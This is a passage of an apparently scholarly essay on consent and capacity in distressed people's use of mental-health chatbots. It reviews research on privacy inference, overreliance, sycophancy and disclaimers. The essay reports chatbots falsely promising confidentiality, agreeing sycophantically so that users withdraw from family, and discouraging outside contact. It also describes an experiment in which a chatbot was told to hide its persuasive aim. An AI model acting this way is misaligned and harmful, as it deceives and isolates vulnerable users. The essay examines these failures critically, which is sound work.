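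A fair account of the risks would include the evidence in favour of chatbots, because a notice that listed only dangers would also misinform users. The same editorial cites a randomised trial in which Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, reduced symptoms of depression compared with a waiting list. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review from August 2026, concludes that nobody has established that chatbot use causes psychiatric deterioration.

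The alternatives to a chatbot might include a crisis line, a pharmacist, a friend, or leaving the decision until morning. Companies have little commercial reason to mention alternatives, and some are out of reach for the people who most need them. Someone who has just lost her job and her insurance, for example, may be unable to afford a therapist. Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon (2023), in *Your robot therapist is not your therapist*, note that where professionals are scarce, people who give up a chatbot can be left without care.

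The fifth fact is who may see the conversation. Chatbots from Character.AI and Meta have told users that their chats are confidential, even though the companies' privacy policies allowed both firms to use the chats for training and marketing and to share them with third parties. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July 2025 that conversations with ChatGPT have no legal confidentiality.

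Larrauri, Martinez-Martin and Torous (2026), in *Reclaiming informed consent to train mental health AI with patient data*, contrast digital platforms with ordinary therapy. A therapist who wants to record a session for training purposes asks for separate consent, which the client can withdraw at any time, whereas digital platforms mostly rely on a click on "I agree". Larrauri and colleagues want companies to ask separately before training models on therapy data. Even then, withdrawing consent might achieve little, because a model that has already learned from the data may remain in use. Users would need to know this before typing anything.

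### What others can work out from a conversation

Privacy notices usually cover the information a company collects, but not what someone could infer from it. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (October 2026), Wang, Keedy and colleagues tried to measure how much personal information a single conversation reveals.

The study used 240 profiles from a national American health survey, with equal numbers of people in low, moderate and serious distress. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, played each person in a conversation with a second model, GPT-5.4, which could not see the profile. Claude was instructed to treat personal information as private and deflect questions that felt too sensitive. GPT-5.4 then read each transcript and tried to infer 21 facts about the person, such as age, occupation and history of counselling, with up to three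 guesses for each.

On average, the first guess was correct for 33 per cent of the facts, or about 7 out of 21. When any of the three guesses counted, this rose to 41 per cent. The person's level of distress made almost no difference. In the most revealing conversation, GPT-5.4 recovered 15 facts, which described a married 43-year-old woman who worked in a hospital, had a child at home, suffered from anxiety and depression, and had received counselling in the past year but was no longer receiving it.

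In 239 of the 240 conversations, GPT-5.4 recovered at least one of six sensitive facts about mental health. The scoring was generous, because one of those facts was the person's level of distress, which had only three possible values, so three guesses would nearly always include the right one. The result mostly holds under a stricter count, as GPT-5.4 correctly identified the person's mental health conditions on its first guess in 222 conversations.

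These figures combine facts that the simulated users mentioned with facts that GPT-5.4 deduced, so they do not show how much a model can infer beyond what people state. Wang and colleagues warn that a conversation about sleep or work could reveal someone's psychiatric history, income or medication. Their results support the claim about psychiatric history much better than the claims about income and medication. GPT-5.4 guessed at income in only 8 conversations and was right the first time in 3, and it guessed at medication in 12 and was right the first time in 10.

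Real people also reveal different things from simulated ones. Wang and colleagues compared the simulated conversations with transcripts of real counselling sessions and found that both revealed about nine of the 21 facts. But the severity of a person's depression came up in 86 per cent of the simulated conversations and 27 per cent of the real ones, while the person's sex was apparent in 25 per cent of the simulated conversations and 86 per cent of the real ones. Wang and colleagues therefore think they probably overestimated how much people reveal about their mental health and underestimated how much they reveal about who they are.

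That second error matters because a conversation can identify someone even if they leave out their name. A diagnosis is more damaging when the transcript also reveals the person's age, job and family situation. A user deciding what to type would want to know that a reader could combine these details.

### A question about medication at one in the morning

Suppose Leila, who is 29, has taken an antidepressant for eight months. At one in the morning she tells a chatbot that the tablets make her feel numb and asks whether she can stop. It replies that numbness is a known side effect and that many people come off the drug. It adds that stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms or bring the depression back, so she should talk to her prescriber first. Leila has not mentioned that she became seriously ill the last time she stopped.

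She has to decide whether to stop the tablets and whether to rely on the chatbot's answer in making that choice. To assess whether she can make both decisions, a clinician might ask one question for each of the four abilities.

| Ability | The clinician's question | An adequate answer | An inadequate answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | "What did it tell you about stopping?" | "Lots of people do, but if you stop suddenly you can feel awful, or the depression can come back. It said to ask my doctor." | "It said lots of people stop, so it's fine." |
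| Appreciation | "Could its answer be wrong for you?" | "Yes. I was really ill last time I stopped, and I never told it that." | "I know it's only an AI and they make mistakes. But it knows me. It would have said if I wasn't safe to stop." |
| Reasoning | "What are your options, and how would you choose?" | "I could stop now or ring the pharmacist tomorrow. I hate feeling numb, but I can't afford to be ill at work this week, so I'll wait." | "The main thing is not being ill at work this week. Stopping might make me ill, so I'll stop tonight." |
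| Expressing a choice | "What have you decided?" | "I'll take tonight's tablet and ring in the morning." She gives the same answer ten minutes later. | "I'm stopping. No, I'll take it. I don't know, what did the chatbot say again?" |

Leila does not have to choose the cautious option to pass. She could weigh the same facts, decide that she cannot bear another numb day, and stop.

Leila's inadequate answer on appreciation shows that she already knows she is talking to an AI and that AIs make mistakes, so reminding her would add nothing. She mistakenly thinks that those facts do not affect her own case, because she believes the chatbot knows her well enough to protect her. Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon cite a study in which users felt that Woebot was "a real person that showed concern", even though it reminded them that it was not.

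This kind of mistake is not enough to show incapacity, because plenty of healthy people trust a chatbot too much, and most would change their minds if someone explained the problem. The clinician should tell Leila that the chatbot doesn't know about her last relapse, and then ask the question again. If she replies that she had better ring someone, she was already able to appreciate the risk and only needed the information. If she insists that the chatbot watches over her and knows things she has never told it, there is much more reason to doubt her capacity.

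### The therapeutic misconception

In 1982 Appelbaum, Loren Roth and Charles Lidz described a similar mistake, drawing on interviews with psychiatric patients in clinical trials. These trials assigned treatments by chance, gave some patients placebos, and kept both patients and doctors from knowing who was taking what. Many patients believed they would get whichever medication was best for them personally, as Henderson, Churchill and colleagues recount in *Clinical Trials and Medical Care* (2007).

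According to *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research*, the patients could often explain placebos and random assignment in theory but made mistakes when asked about their own treatment. One said "I hope it isn't by chance" and thought everyone would probably get the medication they needed. Appelbaum, Roth and Lidz called this the therapeutic misconception. Lidz and Appelbaum later defined it, in *The therapeutic misconception*, as a failure "to appreciate" the difference between research and ordinary treatment. Leila likewise knows the general facts but does not apply them to herself.

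Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon extended the idea to mental health chatbots. They say users have a therapeutic misconception if they underestimate a chatbot's limits and overestimate the therapy it can provide. They blame advertising that borrows the language of therapy, the bond that users form with the chatbot, and biased systems that serve some groups worse than those groups expect. They also blame the promise of self-sufficiency, which can make people who are facing a problem without help feel that they are dealing with it.

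Their example is an invented patient called Jane, who can no longer afford weekly therapy. Her therapist recommends a chatbot to monitor her mood between occasional sessions, and Jane comes to expect from it what she got from the therapist. When she later has suicidal thoughts, the chatbot offers standard exercises and helpline numbers, which disappoint her. It also alerts the therapist, who rings her. Jane misjudged the chatbot, but she was not relying on it alone, and the arrangement for emergencies worked.

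The extension also changes what the misconception is about. The patients in 1982 were mistaken about the trial's purpose, thinking its procedures were there to treat them. Henderson and colleagues leave overestimating the benefits out of their definition because someone can be too hopeful about a trial while understanding what it is for. Under that definition, Jane is too optimistic but has no therapeutic misconception. A closer parallel would be a user who thinks a chatbot's replies serve only her interests, when a company designed it for millions of people and profits from their use of it. Telling her what the chatbot cannot do would not correct this belief. She would also need to know that the company has its own interests and does not owe her a therapist's duty of care.

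Bélisle-Pipon moves towards this version in his 2026 article, arguing that companies design chatbots to keep people talking even when this conflicts with their care. He thinks that seven lawsuits filed against OpenAI in 2025, including those by Brooks and over Enneking's death, bear out the earlier warning. But the allegations were untested when he wrote, and all seven complaints cite the 2023 paper, so it is unsurprising that they fit its argument. *Exploring Student Perceptions of Generative AI Therapists and Their Benefits and Challenges* provides a little independent evidence. Some students in that study believed that generative AI could offer therapy comparable to a professional's.

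It may be possible to correct the misconception without driving people away. *Reducing therapeutic misconception* (2017) was a randomised experiment in which people considered joining hypothetical clinical trials. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Misconception* reports that an educational video made the misconception less common without making people less willing to take part. If the same were true of chatbots, companies would have less to fear from being candid. However, someone considering an imaginary trial has much less at stake than Leila does.

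### Venting, medication and suicidal crisis

On the sliding scale, riskier choices require stronger evidence of capacity, and venting to a chatbot requires hardly any. A man who complains about his manager for half an hour will probably come to no harm even if he misunderstands how the chatbot works, so the ordinary assumption that adults have capacity is enough. He mainly needs to know who might read the conversation, especially if he is using his employer's account.

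How much understanding a user should have to show before acting on a chatbot's answer about medication depends on what they are about to do. If Leila plans to ring a pharmacist, nobody has to examine her reasoning. If she plans to stop taking her medication tonight, she should be able to restate the risks and explain why the chatbot's answer might be wrong for her. Someone who wants to stop taking an epilepsy drug should have to show more, because missing doses can cause seizures. But continuing isn't always safer than stopping. If a man's face has begun to swell after he took a new tablet, taking the next one may be the more dangerous choice.

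The stakes are highest in a suicidal crisis. Typing to a chatbot may do no harm, and for some people it may be the only conversation they can manage. The greater danger is usually in relying on it instead of someone who could come to help. If a chatbot refused to talk until users had proved their capacity, those who could not would lose the conversation without gaining any other help.

One conversation can also pass through all three situations, so evidence that was good enough when a woman was complaining about work may not be enough when she mentions suicide two hours later. She needs to show very little if she wants to keep typing while her brother drives over, but if she refuses all human contact because she believes the chatbot will keep her safe, she needs to show that she knows it cannot physically intervene.

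## Is a distressed person's reliance on a chatbot voluntary?

Consent has to be voluntary as well as informed. Leila, who asked a chatbot about stopping her antidepressant, could pass every part of a capacity interview and still not be choosing freely when she relies on the chatbot. Nobody forces people to open a chatbot, but many who open one in distress feel unable to tell anyone else, and the product may strengthen that feeling.

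### What makes a choice involuntary

Bioethicists usually worry about coercion, manipulation and undue influence. A person coerces someone by making a credible threat. *Autonomy and couples’ joint decision-making in healthcare* gives the example of a woman who has breast reconstruction because her partner threatens to leave her otherwise. If he persuades her with reasons instead, the choice is still hers. Manipulation covers intentional influences between coercion and persuasion, such as quietly removing one of her options. Undue influence overlaps with coercion and manipulation, and usually means pressure from someone in authority or an incentive that is hard to resist. *Informed consent in cancer clinical drug trials in China* mentions investigators who exaggerated how well a treatment worked or played down known side effects.

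Appelbaum, Lidz and Klitzman (2009), in *Voluntariness of Consent to Research*, propose a narrower test based on American law. An influence makes a decision involuntary only if someone else exerts it on purpose, has no right to exert it, and changes the decision by doing so. A doctor has no right to threaten to drop a patient unless she joins a study, because he owes her care. A wife may have the right to say she will leave unless her husband joins a study to treat his drinking, because spouses are free to leave. By the same reasoning, the partner's threat over breast reconstruction might be legitimate, so the two accounts could classify it differently.

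Under this test, fear and confusion can make a decision incompetent but not involuntary, because they come from inside the person. Appelbaum and colleagues cite a US Supreme Court case about a man who said hallucinated voices had told him to confess to a murder. The court upheld the confession because there was no evidence that the police had coerced him. Likewise, whether illness distorts someone's reasons for relying on a chatbot is a question of capacity. Voluntariness concerns what other people, including the chatbot company, have done to influence the choice.

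Writers disagree about whether a lack of alternatives makes a choice involuntary. Appelbaum and colleagues say it normally doesn't, since otherwise no poor person could consent to research. *Distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate conditions on research participation* similarly defends the choices of desperate patients who have no other treatment. On the other side, *Contemporary human rights violations in female sterilization care* describes "constrained market consent", in which a woman has full information and no incentive to agree, but no other way to limit her fertility. *The concept of voluntary consent* says the answer depends on the circumstances and on the person's psychological capacities.

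Applied to chatbots, the strict view would oddly mean that a woman who cannot get a therapist is unable to consent to the one kind of help she can get, so respecting her autonomy would leave her without help. It seems better to accept her choice and hold the company to a higher standard. Simmons (1998), in *Forms and conditions*, lists exploitation and unfair bargaining advantage among the things that make consent non-voluntary, and a company can exploit people who have no other help even if it did not cause their situation.

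### Why people turn to a chatbot

Many people who confide in chatbots have other help available. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 American adults who had recent mental health concerns and had used AI for emotional support in the past year. The team based the survey questions on its analysis of 230 Reddit posts about such use. Of the respondents, 71.3 per cent were in therapy or taking psychiatric medication. Just over half had wished they were dead or thought about killing themselves in the past year.

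Participants could give several reasons for turning to AI instead of a person.

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Did not want to burden or worry another person | 62.4% |
| Worried about judgement or misunderstanding | 53.0% |
| Had no one they trusted to talk to | 40.1% |
| Could not afford professional support | 30.7% |
| Could not get professional support soon enough | 29.2% |
| Did not think the concern was serious enough for professional help | 27.7% |
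| Afraid of what might happen if they told a professional | 21.3% |

The survey listed more reasons about relationships than about access to care, which may have skewed the results. Still, twice as many people chose the burden item as chose cost. The gap between the first and third rows also means that at least a fifth of participants worried about burdening someone but did not say they had no one to trust. Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, found that people in Reddit discussions also valued being able to talk without being judged or imposing on anyone.

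One participant, for example, was afraid of being admitted to hospital because nobody else could look after their husband, who has Alzheimer's disease.

### Similar benefits, more harm

Three-quarters of the participants often or very often found their conversations helpful or relieving, and 3 per cent found them harmful that often. People with suicidal thoughts in the past year reported about as much benefit as the others.

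Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants whether a chatbot had ever encouraged or normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to other people, or reinforced a groundless belief. Fifty-four per cent reported at least one of these. The share was higher among people with active suicidal thoughts (67 per cent) than among those without (44 per cent), and 19 of the 21 people who had been psychiatric inpatients in the past year reported at least one. People with any suicidal thoughts also relied more on AI, by about half a standard deviation. At that difference, a randomly chosen participant with such thoughts would be more reliant than a randomly chosen participant without them about 63 times in 100.

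More frequent AI users did not report more of the harmful behaviour, so heavy use does not explain the pattern. Chatbots may respond worse to what very ill people write, or illness may affect how people interpret and remember the replies.

Reliance was higher among people whose chatbot had acted like a human therapist, promised confidentiality or encouraged them to keep talking. A company can change these features, which makes them more relevant to voluntariness than the user's diagnosis is. But the correlations were modest (0.24 to 0.33), and the reliance may have come first, since someone who already relies on a chatbot may ask it to act like a therapist.

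Participants also ranked six possible replies to a user who says they are thinking about killing themselves and partly want to do it. Three replies gave crisis resources or handed the user to a human, and three continued the conversation or tailored it to the user. The researchers subtracted the average rank of the first three from that of the other three to get a score from −3 to +3. A positive score favours resources or a handoff. People without suicidal thoughts in the past year averaged +1.30, those with such thoughts averaged +0.54, and those with two or more markers of risk averaged +0.07.

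The highest-risk group's average score of +0.07 means that they had almost no preference, not that they rejected outside help. Across the whole sample, 21.8 per cent ranked an immediate handoff first and 24.8 per cent ranked it last. The section "What may be done without consent when capacity is in doubt?" covers whether anyone may override a user who doesn't want a handoff.

The survey took place at a single point in time, so it cannot show whether chatbots made anyone more suicidal or more reliant. Participants recalled up to a year of conversations, and nobody checked the transcripts. The crisis was also hypothetical, and someone who calmly ranks six replies on a survey site may want something different in a real one.

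### What happens when people don't get to choose

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, separated people's choice of a chatbot from the effects of talking to one. In two experiments, participants said whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to text with one or the other for five minutes, regardless of their preference. The analysis covered 944 people.

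People who chose the AI and got it rated the conversation higher than people who talked to a human did. People who wanted a human but got the AI mostly did not rate it higher, although they were somewhat more satisfied. The AI's messages to both groups scored equally empathic on an automated rating, so the choice apparently made the conversation feel better. Ratings from people who sought out a chatbot are therefore a poor guide to how well it would suit someone who turned to it because no human was available.

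The conversation also changed what people wanted next. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to the AI chose an AI for a future conversation, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a human. The effect held whether they had originally preferred an AI or a human.

A longer study with OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The share who would choose AI to discuss personal issues rose from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 per cent (people could choose both). Among those the researchers told to discuss personal topics, the share choosing AI rose by 11.6 percentage points and the share choosing a human fell by 10.3. Neither share changed much among those who discussed impersonal topics.

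Shi and colleagues measured stated preferences and did not track whom people actually turned to. But the results suggest that someone who starts using a chatbot for spreadsheets and later talks to it about marital trouble may come to prefer chatbots when they otherwise would not have. That alone does not make the preference involuntary, since people often come to like things they tried by accident, and talking to a human shifted preferences towards humans in the same way.

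However, a person who keeps choosing the chatbot may never discover that the choice is based on a mistaken belief. Participants who talked to a stranger found the stranger much less judgemental than they had expected. Varadarajan and colleagues cite experiments in which people underestimated how willing others were to help and overestimated the inconvenience of helping. Each finding is a reason to doubt that the fear of being a burden is usually accurate, though neither shows that a suicidal person is wrong about their own family.

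### When reliance becomes overreliance

Frequent use alone does not show that someone has lost control of their choice. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) say in *From Reliance to Overreliance* that emotional reliance becomes overreliance when it grows more intense, compulsive or exclusive, or reduces the person's autonomy. They studied 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, two AI companion services.

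In 63.2 per cent of the histories, at least one message showed behaviour the researchers associate with overreliance. The figure is high mainly because their list of behaviours is broad. The most common was treating the AI as a genuine companion, for example by asking about its "life as a spy". The behaviours closest to a loss of free choice were much rarer. Users left emotional judgements to the AI in 13 histories, said they had no need to talk to others in 5, and returned to the AI compulsively in 1. The researchers found observable harm linked to the AI relationship in 12 histories (10.5 per cent), most often negative emotions or dependency. One user told her AI companion that she would hold it responsible if she broke up with her boyfriend and it went badly.

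Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether language models could spot the 14 behaviours. At least one set-up did reasonably well on 12 of them. None did well on compulsive return or having no need to talk to others, probably because there were so few examples. A company worried about voluntariness would particularly want to detect these two.

Even the successful detectors would be less reliable in practice. In the tests, one message in five contained the target behaviour, but in real use, users deferred to the AI's emotional judgement in only about one message in 146. Suppose a detector caught 93 per cent of deferring messages in the test and 93 per cent of its flags were correct. At the real frequency, only about a quarter of its flags would be correct. This estimate may be slightly too pessimistic, because the researchers deliberately made half of the test messages without the target behaviour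 difficult to classify.

Someone also has to decide how much reliance is too much. Nguyen and colleagues warn that calling reliance excessive can involve assumptions about how people ought to seek comfort, especially people who have few other places to find it. They want more intrusive interventions to require stronger evidence, much like the sliding scale for capacity. Mistakenly prompting a user to reflect does little harm, but mistakenly cutting off a supportive relationship could do real damage.

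### How an agreeable chatbot shapes the choice

Sycophancy can affect voluntariness by changing what a user believes about the alternatives. Suppose Nadia thinks her sister is tired of hearing about her depression. She tells a chatbot that her sister took two days to answer a message, and it replies that Nadia deserves people who make time for her. The next night, Nadia is more certain and describes her sister more harshly, and the chatbot bases its reply on that description. After a month, she talks only to the chatbot. She could truthfully say that she prefers it, but her preference depends on a belief that the chatbot helped build.

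*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop between chatbot and user. The title refers to a psychiatric condition in which two people share and reinforce a delusion. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that support what they already think. The chatbot's agreement strengthens the user's belief, and the user's next message then pushes the chatbot further in the same direction.

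To illustrate the loop, the researchers had OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini play both user and chatbot in 300 conversations. Each began with the user wondering whether colleagues had deliberately left them out of a lunch. The same model rated how paranoid each message was. A more paranoid message from either side predicted a more paranoid reply, and the user influenced the chatbot (a coefficient of 0.52) more than the chatbot influenced the user (0.37).

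The experiment is weak evidence about how people respond because it used simulated users, which the researchers had instructed to express varying degrees of paranoia. Dohnány and colleagues call much of their proposal speculative, though two of them report similar patterns in their own patients with emerging psychosis or mania. The group expects people with psychosis to be more vulnerable because they tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, and isolated people because they have fewer chances to check an idea with someone else.

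It is hard to say whether Nadia's chatbot made her choice involuntary. Its influence was external and may well have changed her decision, but Appelbaum and colleagues also require the influence to be intentional, and nobody at the company intended to turn her against her sister. They assume that one person is influencing another. If a company learns that its chatbot discourages users from calling their families, and doesn't fix it because those users stay online longer, the influence starts to look intentional.

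Prior agreement could affect whether reliance is voluntary. *Choosing how to decide*, a paper on end-of-life care, argues that an influence is not undue if the person has validly consented to it, as with hypnosis. Nadia could in principle ask for a companion that always takes her side, but she would have to know beforehand how it might affect her beliefs. Few users seem to want such a companion. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 73.8 per cent of participants had encountered sycophancy, and participants rejected it more firmly than any other chatbot behaviour.

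### A reasonable choice or a narrowed one?

Much of the survey supports treating reliance on a chatbot as a reasonable choice. Most participants used one alongside professional care, and telling another person can have harmful consequences. The participant whose husband has Alzheimer's knew what hospital admission would mean for him. High-risk users' weaker preference for a handoff may also come from experience, since some had been in hospital and knew what could follow.

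The same answers also fit a choice narrowed by illness. According to the interpersonal theory of suicide, believing that others would be better off without you contributes to the wish to die. For some people, "I don't want to be a burden" may therefore be a symptom as well as a reason, like Daniel's belief that medicine only works on people who deserve to get better. The survey results don't show when this is so, because participants were asked about burdening or worrying another person, not about whether others would be better off without them. The 16.3 per cent of participants with the fewest alternatives, who used AI as their only support, are also a concern because 70 per cent of them had had suicidal thoughts in the past year.

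Neither interpretation fits everyone, but distressed people's choices deserve the ordinary presumption that they are voluntary, because there is still little evidence that chatbots override those choices. The presumption is weakest when a user wants to stop but cannot, or when the chatbot has helped to convince them that nobody else will listen. Even then, a company can leave the chatbot available but stop it from promising confidentiality it cannot provide or agreeing that a user's friends are sick of them.

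It could also make other people easier to reach. In the survey, participants whose chatbot had suggested a friend, relative or peer were more likely to report contacting someone they trusted, while suggesting professional or crisis support had no detectable link with contacting anyone. This is only a correlation, but it suggests a modest test for a case like Nadia's, in which the chatbot offers to help her write a two-line message asking whether her sister has time to talk. Her sister's answer would be better evidence than anything the chatbot could say about her sister.

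## Do disclaimers and reminders work?

Companies mostly tell users about a chatbot's limits through disclaimers, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes". Some also use identity reminders, notices that the user is talking to an AI. Leila, who wanted to stop her antidepressant, could have read both and still believed the chatbot would have warned her if stopping were dangerous.

### What a notice is for

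People who disagree about whether notices work often have different purposes in mind. A company may use a notice to tell users that they are talking to software, or what the software cannot do. It may want users to act differently, for example by checking an answer with a pharmacist. It may also want a defence if someone sues.

The test of a disclaimer for informed consent is whether people understand it, even if they don't change their behaviour. Suppose a man reads that a chatbot cannot send help, realises that this applies to him tonight, and keeps typing because it calms him. He has made an informed choice to keep relying on it. A warning that frightened him away without explaining anything would have changed his behaviour but left him uninformed.

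Of the purposes a disclaimer can serve, legal protection depends least on how users respond, since a company may only need to show that it displayed the notice. Even that protection seems limited. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on its website. That case concerned an air fare, and a court might see a suicidal user's reliance on a general-purpose chatbot differently.

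### From the screen to a decision

According to *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), research on warnings usually describes a sequence in which people notice a warning, understand it and respond. The table divides this sequence into six steps for a distressed chatbot user and gives an invented example of how each could fail when the notice reads "This is an AI. It can make mistakes and is no substitute for professional care."

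| Step | How it might fail |
|---|---|
| Noticed | She has seen the line hundreds of times and looks only at the reply. |
| Read | She is too agitated to get past the first few words. |
| Understood | She thinks "mistakes" means wrong dates and bad arithmetic. |
| Believed | She assumes the lawyers insisted on it and nobody means it. |
| Applied to herself | She thinks it makes mistakes with other people, but it knows her. |
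| Acted on | She knows she should ring someone and cannot face it. |

Small losses at each step add up. If there are six steps from noticing a notice to acting on it, and 80 per cent of the users who reach each step complete it, only 26 in 100 will act on the notice. Making the notice so large that everybody notices it would raise that to 33. The real percentages are unknown, but the example shows why a more prominent notice may achieve little if the main problem comes at a later step.

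Distress probably impairs some steps more than others. Stressed people react more to whatever stands out, so they may be likely to notice a striking message. Their understanding is more likely to suffer, as it did among the frightened and angry readers of a consent form. The last step, acting on the message, can fail even when all the others succeed. One person in Ajmani and colleagues' study got frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline". They went to sleep without calling one.

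Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely*, describe alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that keep proving unfounded. A user who has seen the same disclaimer under a recipe, a poem and a holiday plan has little reason to read it again under an answer about medication.

### Disclaimers have become rarer

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions, three times each, to language models released from 2022 to 2025. They counted explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional as disclaimers, but not suggestions to see a doctor. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3 per cent for models released in 2022 to 12.4 per cent for 2023, 7.5 per cent for 2024 and 0.97 per cent for 2025.

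The starting figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which added a disclaimer to 80.7 per cent of its answers about mental health but 0.3 per cent of those about medication safety. Leila's question would therefore almost never have produced a disclaimer, even in 2022. Of the four models from 2025, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers at all, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave none on mental health.

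Sharma and colleagues tested the models through developer interfaces, so a company's own app may still have displayed a fixed notice. *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) cites research with much higher counts, in which 70 to 100 per cent of chatbot responses included a disclaimer about health advice. That research may have used a looser definition that includes recommendations to seek professional help, which chatbots give far more often than descriptions of their own limits.

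Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran a newer audit, *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, in September 2026. It consisted of 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, in which a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down outside help up to ten times. All 17 chatbots recommended outside help, nearly always in the first reply. After a refusal, they acknowledged their own limitations in 35.5 per cent of replies on average. Of the five chatbots with two versions to compare, four acknowledged their limitations less often in the newer version.

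Some replies came close to doing the opposite of a disclaimer. When the simulated user declined a crisis line and asked to keep talking, Claude Opus 5 answered "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere", though it also asked about the user's safety. Among the 17 chatbots, those that stopped recommending outside help sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. For a real user, the reassurance in such a reply might outweigh the caution in any notice printed below it.

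### Most people already know it is an AI

Identity labels have little effect if users already know what the label says. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested this with 1,500 British adults. Each participant talked to a chatbot that was instructed to argue for a government policy and hide its aim of persuading them. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no label, a prominent AI label before and during the conversation, or the same label with the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its goal.

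People's support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and 13.1 points with one, and the analysis ruled out any effect of the label larger than 3.7 points. In terms of the six steps, people noticed the label, since 97.8 per cent recalled it correctly, but they learned nothing from it. In every group, with or without the label, 98 to 99 per cent said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Nearly 30 per cent of those who had seen no label remembered one.

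When people also saw the chatbot's instructions, the shift in their support fell to 6.3 points. They rated the conversation as more manipulative and felt somewhat colder towards the chatbot, but they didn't cut the conversation short. Because the researchers disclosed the position, the method and the concealment together, the experiment cannot show which mattered most.

The result suggests that telling a support chatbot's users about the company's interests, such as keeping them online, would teach them more than reminding them again that the chatbot is an AI.

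The comparison with a support chatbot is loose, though, because the chatbot in the experiment had a specific hidden goal, while a company's interest in keeping users is harder to connect to any particular reply. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also warn that the effect may weaken as people get used to disclosures. If a disclosure made a suicidal person distrust everything the chatbot wrote, they might dismiss its advice to call someone.

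### Learning the limits

There is better evidence that people can learn about a chatbot's limits from a notice. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots*, asked 768 college students to imagine that their university had introduced a chatbot for questions about stress, sleep and similar problems. The researchers randomly varied whether the chatbot's description included a professional-boundary warning and, separately, whether it promised to protect students' privacy. Students given the warning read that the chatbot was no substitute for diagnosis, psychotherapy, crisis intervention or medical treatment, and that they should contact professionals or emergency services if their distress was severe or urgent.

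The table gives average ratings from 1 to 5, combining students who did and did not read the privacy promise.

| Rating | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the chatbot's limits | 3.37 | 4.01 |
| Risk of overreliance | 3.07 | 2.54 |
| Intention to seek professional help | 3.37 | 3.87 |
| Intention to use the chatbot appropriately | 3.47 | 3.74 |

The warning raised awareness by 0.96 standard deviations, a large effect. If you picked at random one student who had read the warning and one who hadn't, the first would score higher about 75 times in 100. The effects on overreliance and help-seeking were about three-quarters of a standard deviation each. Students were randomly assigned to read the warning or not, so the warning caused these differences.

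Zhang and colleagues also report that students who were more aware of the limits had a lower risk of overreliance (path coefficient −0.35) and a stronger intention to seek help (0.35). These are correlations between answers to the same questionnaire. The researchers assigned the warning at random but could not assign awareness, so the study does not establish that greater awareness caused either difference.

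It is also unclear how well the students' answers predict what they would do. The warning advised them to contact a professional if their distress became severe, and the questionnaire then asked whether they would. A student could agree because she had just read that advice. Nobody used a chatbot or sought help during the study, and the students' average distress was 2.6 out of 5, so most were probably not in crisis.

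The warning in Zhang and colleagues' experiment made students slightly more willing to use the chatbot as a supplement to other help, which may reassure companies that fear losing users. Perhaps the warning made the chatbot seem more honest. One participant in Todkar's survey of 52 people had more confidence in an AI because its disclaimer made it seem aware of its limitations. If that reaction is common, a disclaimer could make people trust wrong answers more. But the students' increased willingness came with a lower self-rated risk of overreliance, which is some evidence against this worry.

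### Acting on a warning

The best-known disclaimer did not change behaviour in a randomised trial. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases to diagnose. After each diagnosis, the students saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, supporting the other answer. They changed their diagnosis 15.9 per cent of the time with a warning and 15.3 per cent without one.

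The paper's title slightly overstates the findings. The margin of error was wide enough that the warning could have more than halved or more than doubled the odds of a student changing the diagnosis. The students also gave ChatGPT's advice unusually little weight, so there was little overreliance for a warning to correct. A person who believes that a chatbot knows her better than anyone else does might respond differently.

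A warning may also reduce people's reliance without improving their judgement. Bo and colleagues tested a standing disclaimer and two other measures on 400 people who used AI advice to solve logic problems and estimate quantities. According to Blanchard and colleagues' summary, each measure reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but they generally did not help people rely on the advice when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. Some participants became more confident after relying on the AI badly. Indiscriminate doubt could harm a distressed user. If Leila trusted everything the chatbot wrote a little less, she might also ignore its advice to talk to her prescriber.

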